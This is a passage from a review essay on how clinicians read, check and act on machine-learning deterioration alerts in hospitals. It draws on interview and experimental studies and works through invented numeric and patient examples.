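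All five clinicians also said in interviews that a rise in predicted risk would always lead them to reassess the patient, however uncertain the score. But a nurse who gets her ninth false alert of the night may not do so, and she might treat a wide uncertainty range as a reason to wait.

The clinicians cared more about where the uncertainty came from. Before the interviews, the researchers had publicly registered a prediction that clinicians would not mention gaps in the data as a source of uncertainty, but all five did. Four said they took less notice of a model when they knew of a problem with data collection, such as a sensor that had fallen off. A nurse who sees "no blood pressure for 40 minutes" can take the blood pressure and check whether the estimate changes, whereas from a range of 5% to 50% she learns only that she should be careful.

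Harrigan and colleagues recommend showing the trend of the predictions and making the sources of uncertainty easy to reach from the main screen. The advice makes sense, but it rests on five people's reactions to sketches. The participants were a convenience sample of hospital collaborators who already knew about such models, and one of the researchers had helped build the model in the example. The study shares some weaknesses with the Toronto interviews, and its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

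Clinicians consulted about the dementia tool asked for confidence intervals and for information on how its developers had built the models and how well the models performed. But they would be reading the results in a clinic, where a doctor has time to consider an interval and discuss it with the patient.

### How much to put on the screen

Including every addition suggested so far would fill the screen. *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons from psychology for leaving things out. Experts in many fields make decisions using a small number of relevant pieces of information, called cues. In the studies the paper cites, radiologists used two to six cues and pathologists one to four. Experts are better than novices at choosing which information to use, but they don't necessarily use more of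 it.

The invented screen at the start of this section has seven items: the event, the period, the estimate, the average, the trend, the range and the ages of the data. That is more than the radiologists used. But experts group related facts into patterns and remember each pattern as one thing, which psychologists call chunking. Someone who reads "8% risk of cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours" probably takes in one fact rather than three. Designers can help by placing related information together.

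An experienced nurse reads a patient's oxygen level, the amount of extra oxygen the patient is getting and the breathing rate as one pattern. The oxygen level can be badly misleading if the amount of extra oxygen is missing. A physician in Butler's study described a patient whom a colleague had sent home because the oxygen level looked normal, at 100%. The colleague didn't know that the patient was breathing extra oxygen, and the screen didn't show it. The emergency department then added the amount of extra oxygen to its display.

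Adding irrelevant facts can make decisions worse, even among experts. Jia and colleagues call this the dilution effect. Suppose a patient has a falling blood pressure and a racing pulse, which together suggest shock. If the screen also lists a normal chloride, a normal sodium and a normal temperature, the clinician may feel less worried, although none of these rules out shock. The extra items also take time to read.

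The paper argues from earlier research and doesn't test any of this on alerts. Radiologists and pathologists mostly interpret images, so the number of cues they use doesn't set a limit on how many items a ward screen should show. Still, some of Butler's interviewees held a similar view. One physician said of a full list of contributing factors, "What am I going to do about the chloride at the bottom?" Another thought it was enough to mark each factor's contribution as moderate or high, since only a few people would want the exact amount.

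A common solution is to show a short version first and let users click for the details. A nurse interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) wanted this, with the supporting studies available "when I actually have time". Helman's group let users collapse the recommendations and explanations. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-level screen for adjusting ventilators. Physicians and nurses both liked the first level, but only the physicians found the second useful; the nurses thought it too detailed. A hospital that designs its screen with only physicians may end up with one that is too detailed for the nurses who see the alert first.

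The drawback of this arrangement is that a busy clinician may never open the second level. The first level therefore has to show any information that could reverse the meaning of the score, such as a missing blood pressure or a patient being on extra oxygen. The display can leave this information out when it doesn't apply. For example, a warning that appears only when an important measurement is missing or old takes up no attention on the many occasions when the data are fine.

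Designers also have to consider who else can see the screen. A nurse in Helman's study wanted the display in the patient's room, because everyone looks at the monitor in an emergency. Others worried about relatives, who already watch every change on the monitors and might lose trust in staff who didn't follow a recommendation they could see. So the researchers let staff black out the right-hand side of the screen in patients' rooms.

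### Preference and measured performance

Most of the evidence so far is about what clinicians said they wanted. This evidence helps identify confusing labels and missing information, but people can prefer a display that they read less accurately.

The clearest example comes from Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*. They trained a model on records from 4,608 critically ill patients to predict who would soon need intubation, which means putting a tube into the windpipe so that a machine can help the patient breathe. They displayed its output in three ways, each showing how measurements over the preceding hours had affected the prediction. These were a force plot, which shows how inputs raise or lower the estimate, a bar chart, and a heatmap, a grid of coloured cells that combined the patient's measurements with their effect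 on the estimate. In an online survey, 206 clinicians answered questions that tested whether they understood the charts, and then rated them.

| | Force plot | Bar chart | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who preferred it | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 92% | 90% | 76% |

Clinicians liked the heatmap best but misread it most often. They got about a quarter of the heatmap questions wrong, three times the error rate for the force plot. According to the abstract, the heatmap's fit with clinicians' thinking "enhances interpretability", but the comprehension scores don't support that.

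There are reasons not to dismiss the heatmap, however. It contains more information than the other charts, so questions about it may have been harder, and clinicians would probably get better at reading it with daily use. The overall comprehension score was 78%, but the simple average of the three charts' scores is 86%, so the survey may not have tested each chart equally. The respondents also weren't treating patients when they answered. A hospital choosing between these charts would need to let its own staff practice with them, then test the staff on each chart with the same questions.

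Two older experiments compared displays of patient records, without a model's prediction on the screen. In *ClinicalVis*, Ghassemi, Pushkarna and colleagues (2018) gave 14 clinicians real intensive-care records in two layouts that contained the same information. One imitated a commercial record system. The other, also called ClinicalVis, placed 24 hours of vital signs, laboratory orders and notes on a shared timeline and drew test results as small trend lines. The clinicians acted as doctors supervising patients remotely. They decided whether each patient would need a ventilator, a drug to raise blood pressure, both or neither within 12 hours, and stated how confident they were.

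The clinicians had a better experience with ClinicalVis and spent their time checking their plans instead of searching for data. Yet their forecasts were generally poor, and the researchers concluded that better visualisation had not overcome the information overload. Six of the 14 clinicians spent less than four hours a week in intensive care, which may explain some of the errors. The task was also hard because the researchers had chosen patients who had received neither treatment in the preceding 24 hours. These patients are much like those who trigger an unexpected alert, because the danger isn't obvious yet.

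Pollack and Pratt (2020), in *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians’ Cognitive Load*, studied how 29 senior physicians at Seattle Children's Hospital decided which patients needed care first. The physicians had a significantly lower mental workload with displays that found and highlighted clinically meaningful patterns than with displays in which they had to search for similar information themselves. This fits the argument about cues and grouping, because the highlighting displays had already selected some of the relevant information. It also means that the physicians relied on the designers to have picked the right patterns.

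Wider research on intensive-care displays also shows a mix of measured and reported benefits. *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance* (2019) combined 20 studies of technologies that bring a patient's data together on one screen. Clinicians rated their performance higher and felt less mental effort and time pressure with these displays than with paper records. No type of display was better than the others, and only 10% of the studies took place in clinical settings. Paper is a weak comparison for hospitals that already have electronic records, and clinicians who feel they performed better may not have.

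*Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* (2023) provides a stronger result on how well clinicians read a display. It compared a conventional monitor with one that shows vital signs as changes in an animated figure of the patient. Nurses and physicians in several intensive-care units took in more information from the figure, felt more confident in their diagnoses and reported less workload. However, the figure showed vital signs, not predictions, and the participants worked at a computer and were not caring for patients at the time.

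In these experiments, good displays helped clinicians spend less effort searching and read the screen more accurately. The evidence is better for accuracy than for speed. For a model's own output, the evidence for accuracy comes mainly from the intubation survey, where the choice of chart changed the share of correct answers by 16 percentage points.

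## Rationalising the output: checking it against the patient

A nurse can read the screen correctly and still think the model is wrong. The model estimates that her patient has an 8% risk of cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, but she saw him eating lunch an hour ago. To decide whether to believe the alert, she has to compare it with what she knows about him. The Toronto researchers called this step rationalising.

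For *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Schwartz, George and colleagues interviewed eight nurses and nine prescribing clinicians, nearly all physicians, at two US hospitals. Unlike the Toronto clinicians, who had to imagine the situation, these clinicians had a working model on their own wards. The model, CONCERN, marks each patient on the list with a green, yellow or red circle to show the risk of deterioration. Unusually, it uses how nurses keep records, such as what they write in their notes and how often they measure vital signs, because nurses document differently when a patient worries them. Clinicians can click on the circle to see what raised the score.

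### The checks clinicians describe

Clinicians start from their own impression of the patient. Those in the CONCERN study judged the model's accuracy mainly by whether its colour matched that impression, and some trusted it less when it didn't. Others treated a mismatch as a reason to look again. One physician remembered a patient whose circle had turned yellow only because staff were documenting a lot for unrelated reasons, but was still glad of the prompt to see what had been going on. A doctor covering several wards at night may have no impression to start from, having never met the patient, and one physician expected to rely more on the model during those shifts.

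Clinicians then look for what drove the alert, which can guide the rest of the check. *Explainable machine learning for real-time deterioration alert prediction to guide pre-emptive treatment* (Brankovic, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts when a patient's vital signs will cross the danger limits on an Australian hospital's observation chart. For one patient, the main driver was slow breathing, followed by the oxygen level, extra oxygen and low blood pressure. The researchers read this as failing breathing, which too much opioid painkiller can cause, so a nurse would check the drug chart and see how easily the patient woke. Another patient's drivers were low blood pressure, low temperature, a slow heart rate and the oxygen level, which the researchers read as a sign of infection. The nurse would check different things for these two patients even if the screen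 showed the same percentage for both. The drivers are only clues, since low blood pressure, for example, could also come from bleeding.

One physician wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change", but CONCERN's list of drivers may show only that nurses have been measuring vital signs more often than usual. The obvious way for a clinician to follow that up is to ask the nurse.

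Clinicians also look for a cause that is not in the model's data. A nurse in the study said of a fast heart rate after a heart transplant, "that's abnormal, but it is normal". A transplanted heart beats faster at rest because the operation cuts the nerves that normally slow it. Pain, a drug given ten minutes ago or a slipped sensor can also produce an alarming number in a patient who is not deteriorating.

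Missing information can just as easily hide danger. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes a model trained on the messages that hospital staff page to each other, and compares it with the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that uses data from the patient's record. The two models' predictions matched only moderately, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers think the messages include signs that nurses notice at the bedside but often don't record, such as agitation or difficulty speaking. Earlier research they cite also lists uncontrolled pain as a sign of deterioration. So a nurse who finds her patient in pain has a possible explanation for the fast heart rate, but she still has to ask why he is in pain.

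Many clinicians would settle a disagreement with a model by examining the patient. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave 24 intensive-care clinicians a model's advice on treating sepsis. Eleven said a helpful next step would be a bedside assessment, such as raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds, or an ultrasound scan. One said this would provide "one piece or two pieces of reliable, better quality data" than the algorithm had.

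On a general ward, a full set of vital signs may be enough to check an alert against the patient. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, a review of how ward staff monitor patients, includes an Australian study of 42 nurses who took all five basic measurements in only 6% to 21% of their vital-sign checks. If nobody has counted the patient's breathing since morning, neither the model nor a nurse who checks the alert only against the chart has a recent breathing rate.

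After these checks, the clinician accepts the alert, rejects it or settles on something in between. A nurse might agree that her patient is at more risk than she thought but doubt that he needs a doctor straight away, so she measures his vital signs every hour instead of every four.

### How far an alert should change her mind

Nobody works out probabilities at the bedside, but an example with numbers shows what the checks are for. With the invented ward's sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 95%, an alert is 12 times as likely for a patient who will deteriorate (60%) as for one who won't (5%). Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

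odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity))

If a nurse put her patient's risk of deterioration at 1%, the alert raises it to about 11%, because the odds go from 1:99 to 12:99. Of 10,000 patients like hers, 100 will deteriorate and 60 of those will trigger an alert, but so will 495 of the 9,900 who don't deteriorate, so 60 of the 555 alerts, or about 11%, will be correct. Her patient will probably be fine, but his risk is about eleven times her original estimate.

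This calculation assumes that the alert is new evidence. Suppose a fast heart rate triggered the alert, and the nurse had already measured it and taken it into account when she put the risk at 1%. Nearly all patients with that heart rate would trigger the alert, whether or not they later deteriorated. The ratio for these patients is close to 1, so the alert should hardly change her estimate. But if the trigger was a blood result that arrived while she was with someone else, she should raise her estimate most of the way to 11%, or further if the result is particularly bad.

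| Her estimate before the alert | She had already weighed all of it (ratio 1) | Some of it is new (ratio 3) | All of it is new (ratio 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 57% |

The middle ratio is invented, and in practice she could only guess at it. Still, if she knows what drove the score, she can tell roughly which column applies. Without that information, she may count the same heart rate twice or ignore a blood result she never saw.

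However, she may have seen a finding without weighing it properly. Perhaps she noticed a slightly high heart rate and slightly low blood pressure, but dismissed both because neither was far from normal. If the model has learned that the two together are dangerous, she should raise her estimate even though she already knew about every item on the list. A list that shows each driver separately makes the danger of the combination easy to miss.

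CONCERN creates a risk of double counting between colleagues. One nurse said she could use a red score to support a request for help, as "just evidence that we need to do intervention". But if the score turned red because she had been writing worried notes and checking the patient more often, it largely reflects her own worry. A doctor who hears from her and then sees the score could count the same warning twice, though the score is new information to a doctor who hasn't spoken to her. Some nurses said they had changed, or would change, how they documented to make the score match their own impression, which makes it even less independent of them.

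The bedside check changes the odds again. Suppose that 30% of patients who are going to deteriorate still look well, compared with 80% of those who are not. If the nurse finds her patient looking well, the odds fall to three-eighths of what they were and the risk drops from 11% to about 4%. That is still four times her original estimate, which is a good reason to check him more often. If he looks unwell, the risk rises to about 30%.

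A faulty sensor is different because finding the fault invalidates the evidence altogether. If the alert came from an oxygen reading of 82%, and the reading is 97% once the clinician has refitted the probe, she can go back to her earlier estimate of about 1%.

### Ignoring, negotiating and interrogating

Clinicians often skip these checks or make them after they have decided. In the sepsis study, Sivaraman and colleagues had each participant think aloud while working through four cases from real patient records. Three of the cases came with the model's advice on intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers chose moments when the advice differed from what clinicians had most often done.

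Seven participants ignored the advice in every case. Twelve negotiated, the researchers' term for taking some parts of the advice and leaving or postponing others. For example, one agreed with a small dose of a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation whole, depending on how sure they were, and two accepted at least part of the advice every time. Even the negotiators often decided without the model. Across all four groups, the advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions.

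The participants who ignored the advice usually had reasons. One chose fluids because "She's young and doesn't have heart problems". But the researchers noticed that these participants tended to criticise the recommendation without reconsidering their own assessment. If nothing they found could have changed their decision, this was closer to rationalisation, in the psychological sense, than to checking. Some did become less sure of themselves, though, and one thought harder than usual about vasopressors before giving fluids anyway.

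The study also compared advice in plain text with advice that came with a chart. One chart showed the five measurements that contributed most to the model's assessment of the patient. On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the advice 0.8 points more useful with this chart than with text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.1 points more positive. Yet they chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no advice.

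With only 24 decisions for each version, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Agreement is also a poor measure of whether the charts helped, because nobody knows which treatments were best. One participant rejected a recommendation because they couldn't see why a low level of urea in the blood should lead to fluids and not vasopressors. If the advice was bad, the chart helped by giving the participant a reason to reject it. Negotiating is probably less common with alerts than with treatment advice, because treatment advice has several parts to negotiate over and an alert contains only one claim.

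*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is based on more than 500 hours of observation over ten months in three departments of a US hospital. The 40 radiologists there used AI tools in their normal work to help find lung cancer, find breast cancer or estimate the age of children's bones. None of the tools gave explanations for its results. The radiologists formed an opinion before opening the tool's result, which differed from their opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw.

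Only the lung radiologists regularly took the result into account. When the tool marked a spot they hadn't flagged, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at older scans, which the researchers call "interrogating" the result. One of them rejected one of three unexpected marks and added the other two to his findings. The breast radiologists usually gave the marks a quick look and dismissed them. "I already knew that stuff it marked didn't matter," one said. The children's radiologists went back over the same X-ray and rarely changed their answer.

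The researchers suggest that time, the value of the tool and the other evidence available all contributed. A breast radiologist saw over 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on each. The lung radiologists could check a mark against many thin images of the same chest, while the children's radiologists had one X-ray of a hand. The bone-age tool also gave them only a result, such as 11 years and 8 months, with nothing to look for on the X-ray. A nurse whose alert shows only a score is in much the same position, except that she can go and see the patient.

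*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let medical staff see how a model arrives at its recommendations, so that they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. The lung radiologists regularly made that decision without such an explanation. They had time, a marked place to look and independent evidence to test the model's result against. An explanation might have made the work quicker, and Lebovitz and colleagues still want tools that provide one. Their study doesn't show that interrogating the results led to better diagnoses, because they had no long-term record of which patients had cancer.

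### When clinicians want reasons

How much clinicians want an explanation seems to depend on the case. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in intensive care. Twelve of the 14 said they would use an explanation as a prompt to review the patient and would weigh it alongside everything else they knew. Six said explanations were more useful when the patient's condition or the decision was complex. One nurse thought a bed allocation needed less explaining than a possible pneumonia that staff might confuse with another lung disease.

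Rahman concludes that explanations matter most while staff are getting to know a tool, and less once they have seen it perform well. This is plausible, since a nurse who has answered fifty alerts will have a good idea of what sets them off. But the participants were predicting their own behaviour. Eleven had used only simpler, rule-based tools and three had used no computer-based tools, and the researchers did not follow anyone over time. Only two participants mentioned that a clinician's level of experience affects the need for an explanation, and one of these was a senior nurse talking about junior staff.

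The interviews also covered conflicting explanations. Participants saw two patients, each with two lists of drivers from different methods. For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that set off the ward's alarm at the top, while the other left it out. The conflict didn't worry participants much, as long as the alert itself was accurate. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to staff to find out what was going on.

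However, the model's prediction was correct in every scenario, so participants could overlook a poor explanation without harming the patient. When an alert is wrong, a list of drivers that doesn't fit the patient may be the first sign of the mistake, and a clinician who has learned to overlook odd lists could miss it. The study therefore gives little evidence about whether explanations help staff recognise a wrong alert. Rahman recommends that future studies use predictions that conflict with clinicians' expectations.

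Twelve participants said they would trust the tool more when it matched their own thinking, which may be a weakness as well as a strength. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), who interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, warn in *Clinicians' Voice* that a simple explanation matching the user's expectations can increase confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing view. When an alert is unexpected, the clinician already believes the patient is fine, and so is likely to accept a harmless explanation too easily.

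### Explaining away a true warning

For example, a patient with chronic lung disease may always have a low oxygen level. When an alert triggered mainly by low oxygen appears, the nurse decides that this is normal for him. Because she will usually be right, it is harder to notice when she is wrong.

A harmless explanation for a patient's abnormal reading can justify ignoring an alert. Suppose the model produces an alert for half of all heart-transplant patients who are fine, because the transplant has left them with a fast heart rate, and for 80% of those who are about to deteriorate. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so an alert raises a 1% risk to only about 1.6%. But the transplant explains only a heart rate that is always fast, so this reason holds only if the patient's rate was similar the day before. If his usual rate is 95 and it has climbed to 120 since breakfast, the transplant doesn't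 account for the rise.

Nurses interviewed for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring* found it easier to recognise deterioration in patients they had nursed before, because they could see a change from what was normal for that person. A nurse meeting a patient for the first time may have only a colleague's remark that the patient is always like this, which may no longer be true.

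Research on ordinary warning systems shows that staff often don't call for help when a patient has a warning sign. *Vital sign assessment and nursing interventions in medical and surgical patients* reports 10,383 chart audits from 36 Australian wards in 2016 and 2017. About a quarter of the audits found vital signs that met the hospital's criteria for a warning. Staff called the rapid response system in only 26.8% of those, which leaves nearly 2,000 audits with a warning sign and no call. Not all of these were failures, because some warnings were at a lower level than a full emergency and nurses sometimes responded in other ways. The warnings also came from fixed rules, not a machine-learning model.

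The audits show what staff did, but not what they were thinking. *General ward nurses detection and response to clinical deterioration in three hospitals*, a study from the Kenyan coast, lists causes that earlier research found for failures to recognise or respond to deterioration, including gaps in knowledge, poor monitoring, heavy workloads and fear of reporting. *What factors influence ward nurses' recognition of and response to patient deterioration* adds a concern that measuring vital signs has become a ritual, often left to the most junior staff, who may not think about what the numbers mean.

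None of these is quite the same as explaining a warning away, but they could easily lead to it. A nurse who is afraid of bothering a doctor has a motive to find a harmless cause, and a nurse with too many patients has no time to check whether a harmless explanation is correct. In both cases the chart would record only that nobody called. The research shows that staff often don't escalate, but not how often they had explained the warning away first.

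Clinicians can also use a reassuring score to explain away concern about a patient. A nurse in the study of vital-signs monitoring described telling doctors that a patient was not right and being told "his early warning score is zero he's fine", although she had seen the patient and the score covers only a few measurements.

One protection is to decide beforehand what would prove the harmless explanation wrong. If pain is making the heart race, the rate should fall once the painkiller works. If it hasn't fallen within an agreed time, the nurse calls the doctor. The sepsis clinician who wanted to try fluids first similarly planned to move on to vasopressors if the patient did not respond, probably within a couple of hours.

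### Whether understanding comes first

The Toronto account puts understanding before rationalising, but theories of how experts think give reasons to doubt that the two are separate stages.

One theory is that experts mostly decide what to do by recognising the situation. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it from interviews with fire commanders, who said they seldom compared options. Recognising the kind of fire brought to mind what to expect and what to do. Similarly, a senior nurse who sees a red circle next to the name of a patient who looked grey ten minutes ago may believe the alert and stand up almost at once. She could later describe her decision to an interviewer as two steps even if she hadn't thought in two steps at the time.

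Another theory comes from studies of medical diagnosis in the 1970s, which found that doctors think of a few possible explanations early on and then look for facts that would distinguish between them. For an unexpected alert, the explanations might be bleeding, pain and a loose sensor. The clinician needs facts about the patient but also about the model, such as whether it has the latest blood pressure or takes account of fluids the patient has just had. On this theory, the clinician would return to understanding the output while still checking it.

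Some evidence of this back-and-forth comes from one of the sepsis clinicians, who assumed that the model had based its advice on the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The chart pointed to a change in blood urea instead, and the clinician had to spend more effort working out where the recommendation came from.

Lebovitz and colleagues describe interrogation as building an understanding of the AI result and then reconciling it with one's own view, which matches the Toronto order. But radiologists using the lung tool seem to have done both at once. The tool gave no reasons, so they could only understand a mark by examining that part of the scan, and this was also how they found out whether the mark was right.

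A nurse first has to understand what the alert predicts, and for when, or she will check for the wrong thing. After that, she can work on the remaining questions in any order. Researchers could test this by recording which parts of the screen and chart clinicians open after a real alert, and when they go to the bedside, instead of asking them afterwards.

The order of the steps matters if a hospital wants to build them into its software, for example with a form that makes staff confirm they have read the explanation before they can record a response. Enforcing the order would suit a junior nurse with a puzzling alert better than a senior one who already knows the patient is in trouble. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* reports interviews with 15 nurses and doctors who all regularly receive or respond to early-warning alerts. They wanted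 prediction tools to support their critical thinking and warned against too much protocol.

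## Where a clear display leaves the gap open

Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that a well-designed display is sometimes not enough, but they didn't list the situations they had in mind. Their interviews and later studies suggest at least six in which a clinician can read an alert correctly and still not know what to conclude from it. No single study describes all six, and one alert can involve several.

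| Situation | What the clinician still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| The patient looks well | Why this patient's risk is high |
| The hospital's protocol points the other way | Whether the model has used something the protocol ignores |
| The alert names a risk but no cause | What might be wrong with the patient |
| The score depends on something with no obvious clinical meaning | What that has to do with getting worse |
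| The clinician has information the model lacks | Whether the score would still be high with that information |
| The alert suggests no next step | What to do differently |

### What clinicians get stuck on

Clinicians seem to want reasons mainly when a model disagrees with them. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician interviewed about a prediction tool for HIV care said they would probably open the explanation only if the predicted risk didn't match their own feeling about the patient. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, nine of 20 clinicians said they would be more confident in a recommendation if it came with a rationale, especially if the suggestion was unfamiliar. An expert interviewed for *Realizing the promise of machine learning in precision oncology* thought it would be very hard to convince a physician with an unexplained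 prediction that went "outside of the clinical intuition".

These interviews were about long-term illness and cancer, where a decision can usually wait. On a ward, the clinician usually has less time and has to act on something that hasn't happened yet. Schwartz and colleagues point out that predictions are harder to trust than diagnoses because the patient may show no signs of the predicted event.

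An alert and a patient who looks well conflict less than they seem to. If a patient has an 8% risk of cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, about 92 of 100 such patients will have neither in that time, so a patient who looks well at noon doesn't contradict the estimate. A display that shows the percentage and the period can clear up this misunderstanding, but the clinician may still wonder why this patient's risk is eight times the ward average.

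A clear display helps less when the model's alert conflicts with the hospital's protocol. The clinicians in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* worked at two Brisbane hospitals with a points-based score, in which each level requires a set response. Senior nurses there had seen staff fail to act on their own suspicions because the score was below the threshold. If such a hospital added a machine-learning model, a patient could have a low points score but a high predicted risk, and a nurse who understood both numbers would still have to choose between them. The Brisbane score uses vital signs from a single set of observations, so it would help her to know that the high prediction came from a blood test or a change since yesterday.

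Many clinicians also want to know what triggered an alert. Those using CONCERN, the model that Schwartz and colleagues studied, often asked which single value had turned a patient's circle yellow or red. When a model combines many inputs, there may be no such value.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital whose older sepsis alert followed a simple rule. It appeared when a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. A doctor who knew the rule could say exactly why the alert had appeared, but not whether the patient had an infection, because major surgery or an inflamed pancreas can produce the same signs.

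CONCERN is the clearest example of a score that depends on something with no obvious clinical meaning. Its thorough dashboard shows five categories of input, how much each contributed, the records behind them, the patient's trend and how the patient's score compares with other patients' scores. Yet one physician asked, "when you say vital sign frequency, what does that mean?" A nurse doubted that the frequency of nursing notes could predict anything, because she wrote one note at the end of each shift whether or not anything had happened.

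The nurse understood the input but rejected it as a reason, as one would expect if understanding and rationalising are separate. A sentence explaining that worried nurses tend to write extra notes might have helped. But she may have been right about her own ward, in which case the explanation would have been wrong there. Some of the confusion probably came from poor training, because the hospitals introduced CONCERN during the COVID-19 pandemic and some clinicians felt nobody had taught them about it.

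An input can also make medical sense and still be useless to the clinician. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of age, which may strongly affect a prediction but doesn't help if staff would treat patients of any age the same way.

A clear alert can still irritate clinicians when they have information the model lacks. A junior doctor in Brisbane described patients whose systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) is normally 95. Because the alert threshold was 90, nurses now had to tell the doctor in the middle of the night that it had dropped to 89. Alerts can also put patients at risk. After some strokes, high blood pressure is an expected response for the first day or two, and repeated alerts could push staff into lowering it too quickly.

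Another junior doctor wanted to change the criterion they weren't worried about and see the new score. This would answer the question without explaining the model's reasoning, so a more interactive display may close some of the gap. It wouldn't help with every patient, though. A physician using CONCERN mentioned someone with infections in a rib, a shoulder and a knee at once, and doubted that the model could have learned from enough similar patients.

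Clinicians disagree about whether an alert should suggest what to do. In Brisbane, doctors found points arbitrary and preferred the probability of a specific event, while nurses cared more about recommendations for how to respond. One CONCERN physician wanted a rule linking each score to an action. Others were content with a reason to look further. The physician who wanted the rule also described opening the chart and then going to see the patient if the heart rate had risen.

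*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, the protocol for a trial of a cardiac-arrest model, argues that lists of weighted inputs don't lead to action and that practical guidelines on responding would be more useful. The researchers plan to measure how soon staff take steps such as consulting critical care or changing antibiotics, but the protocol has no results yet to support the argument.

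### One patient, with and without an explanation

The following patient and screen are invented. A 68-year-old man had a hip replacement two days ago. He ate lunch an hour ago, is chatting with the man in the next bed and says he feels fine. His nurse receives an alert and opens this screen.

| Item | Shown on the screen |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 8% chance of cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (ward average 1%) |
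| Trend | Up from 3% at 6 a.m. |
| Range | 5% to 12% |
| Heart rate | 104, up from 82 at 6 a.m. (measured 1 minute ago) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112, down from 138 at 6 a.m. (measured 25 minutes ago) |
| Oxygen level | 96% without extra oxygen (measured 1 minute ago) |
| Haemoglobin | Unchanged since yesterday (measured 9 hours ago) |
| Regular medicine | Bisoprolol |

The nurse can see what the model predicts, over what period and how the risk has changed. She can also see that the vital signs are recent and the blood test is old. But she still doesn't know why a man who has just eaten his lunch would be in danger. A heart rate of 104 could easily come from pain, and a systolic pressure of 112 is normal for many people. She might reasonably give him a painkiller and come back in an hour.

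The display could include one more sentence: "His heart rate has risen despite bisoprolol, which slows the heart, and his blood pressure has fallen; after surgery, this can be an early sign of bleeding."

The risk is still 8%, and every measurement is the same. But two readings that she could dismiss separately now have a possible shared cause, which she can investigate. She can check the wound, look for swelling in the thigh and see whether he is pale. The haemoglobin result is less reassuring than it seemed, because it is nine hours old and he may have started bleeding since. If she calls a doctor, she can describe a pattern that worries her instead of only quoting a percentage.

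She can also test the explanation. If he didn't get his bisoprolol this morning, the faster heart rate is less surprising, although the missed dose wouldn't account for the fall in blood pressure.

An experienced surgical nurse might have made the connection without the extra sentence, since everything she needed was already on the screen. Whether an explanation is necessary therefore depends on the reader as well as the alert, and may differ between nurses on the same shift.

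The sentence also has a drawback, because it puts bleeding in her mind before she has examined him. A blood clot in the lung, another complication of hip surgery, can also raise the heart rate and lower the blood pressure. A nurse educator in Brisbane had seen staff become "obsessed" with sepsis when the patient had a completely different problem. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* therefore recommends that models not suggest diagnoses before someone has assessed the patient, at least when the diagnosis is uncertain.

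The hospital could drop the second half of the sentence and leave the nurse to think of causes. That would reduce the risk of fixing on the wrong one, but it would be least useful to the junior nurse, who most needed the explanation. The second half is also harder to produce, because a model that estimates risk doesn't normally work out causes. Somebody has to supply the medical link between the readings and bleeding.

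### Whether an explanation changes decisions

The example was designed to make the explanation useful. Evidence from real clinicians is much less clear. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers (specialists in ultrasound scans) respond to a model's predictions, and they write that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions "remains poorly understood".

Diprose, Buist and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure the effect in *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*. They surveyed 170 physicians about an imaginary calculator that estimated the risk of a blood clot in the lung. According to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, the calculator's output also included a treatment recommendation, such as discharging the patient. The researchers presented the risk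 in different ways and looked at whether physicians understood the output, could explain it to a patient and intended to follow it.

Physicians who understood the output and felt able to explain it also tended to trust it, and 88% preferred a model with explanations to one without. This supports, in a much larger group, the Toronto finding that clinicians want reasons. But *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* points out that the survey didn't ask physicians to choose between explanation and accuracy. In that study, members of the public on two citizens' juries had to weigh the two, and the results were very different from the survey's.

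The survey also measured trust by physicians' intended behaviour. Physicians can become more willing to follow a model without making better decisions. Suppose that, of 100 alerts, 20 are correct and 80 are false, and staff act on half of each. The table compares two ways an added explanation might change their response.

| | No explanation | Explanation makes every alert more convincing | Explanation helps staff tell alerts apart |
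|---|---|---|---|
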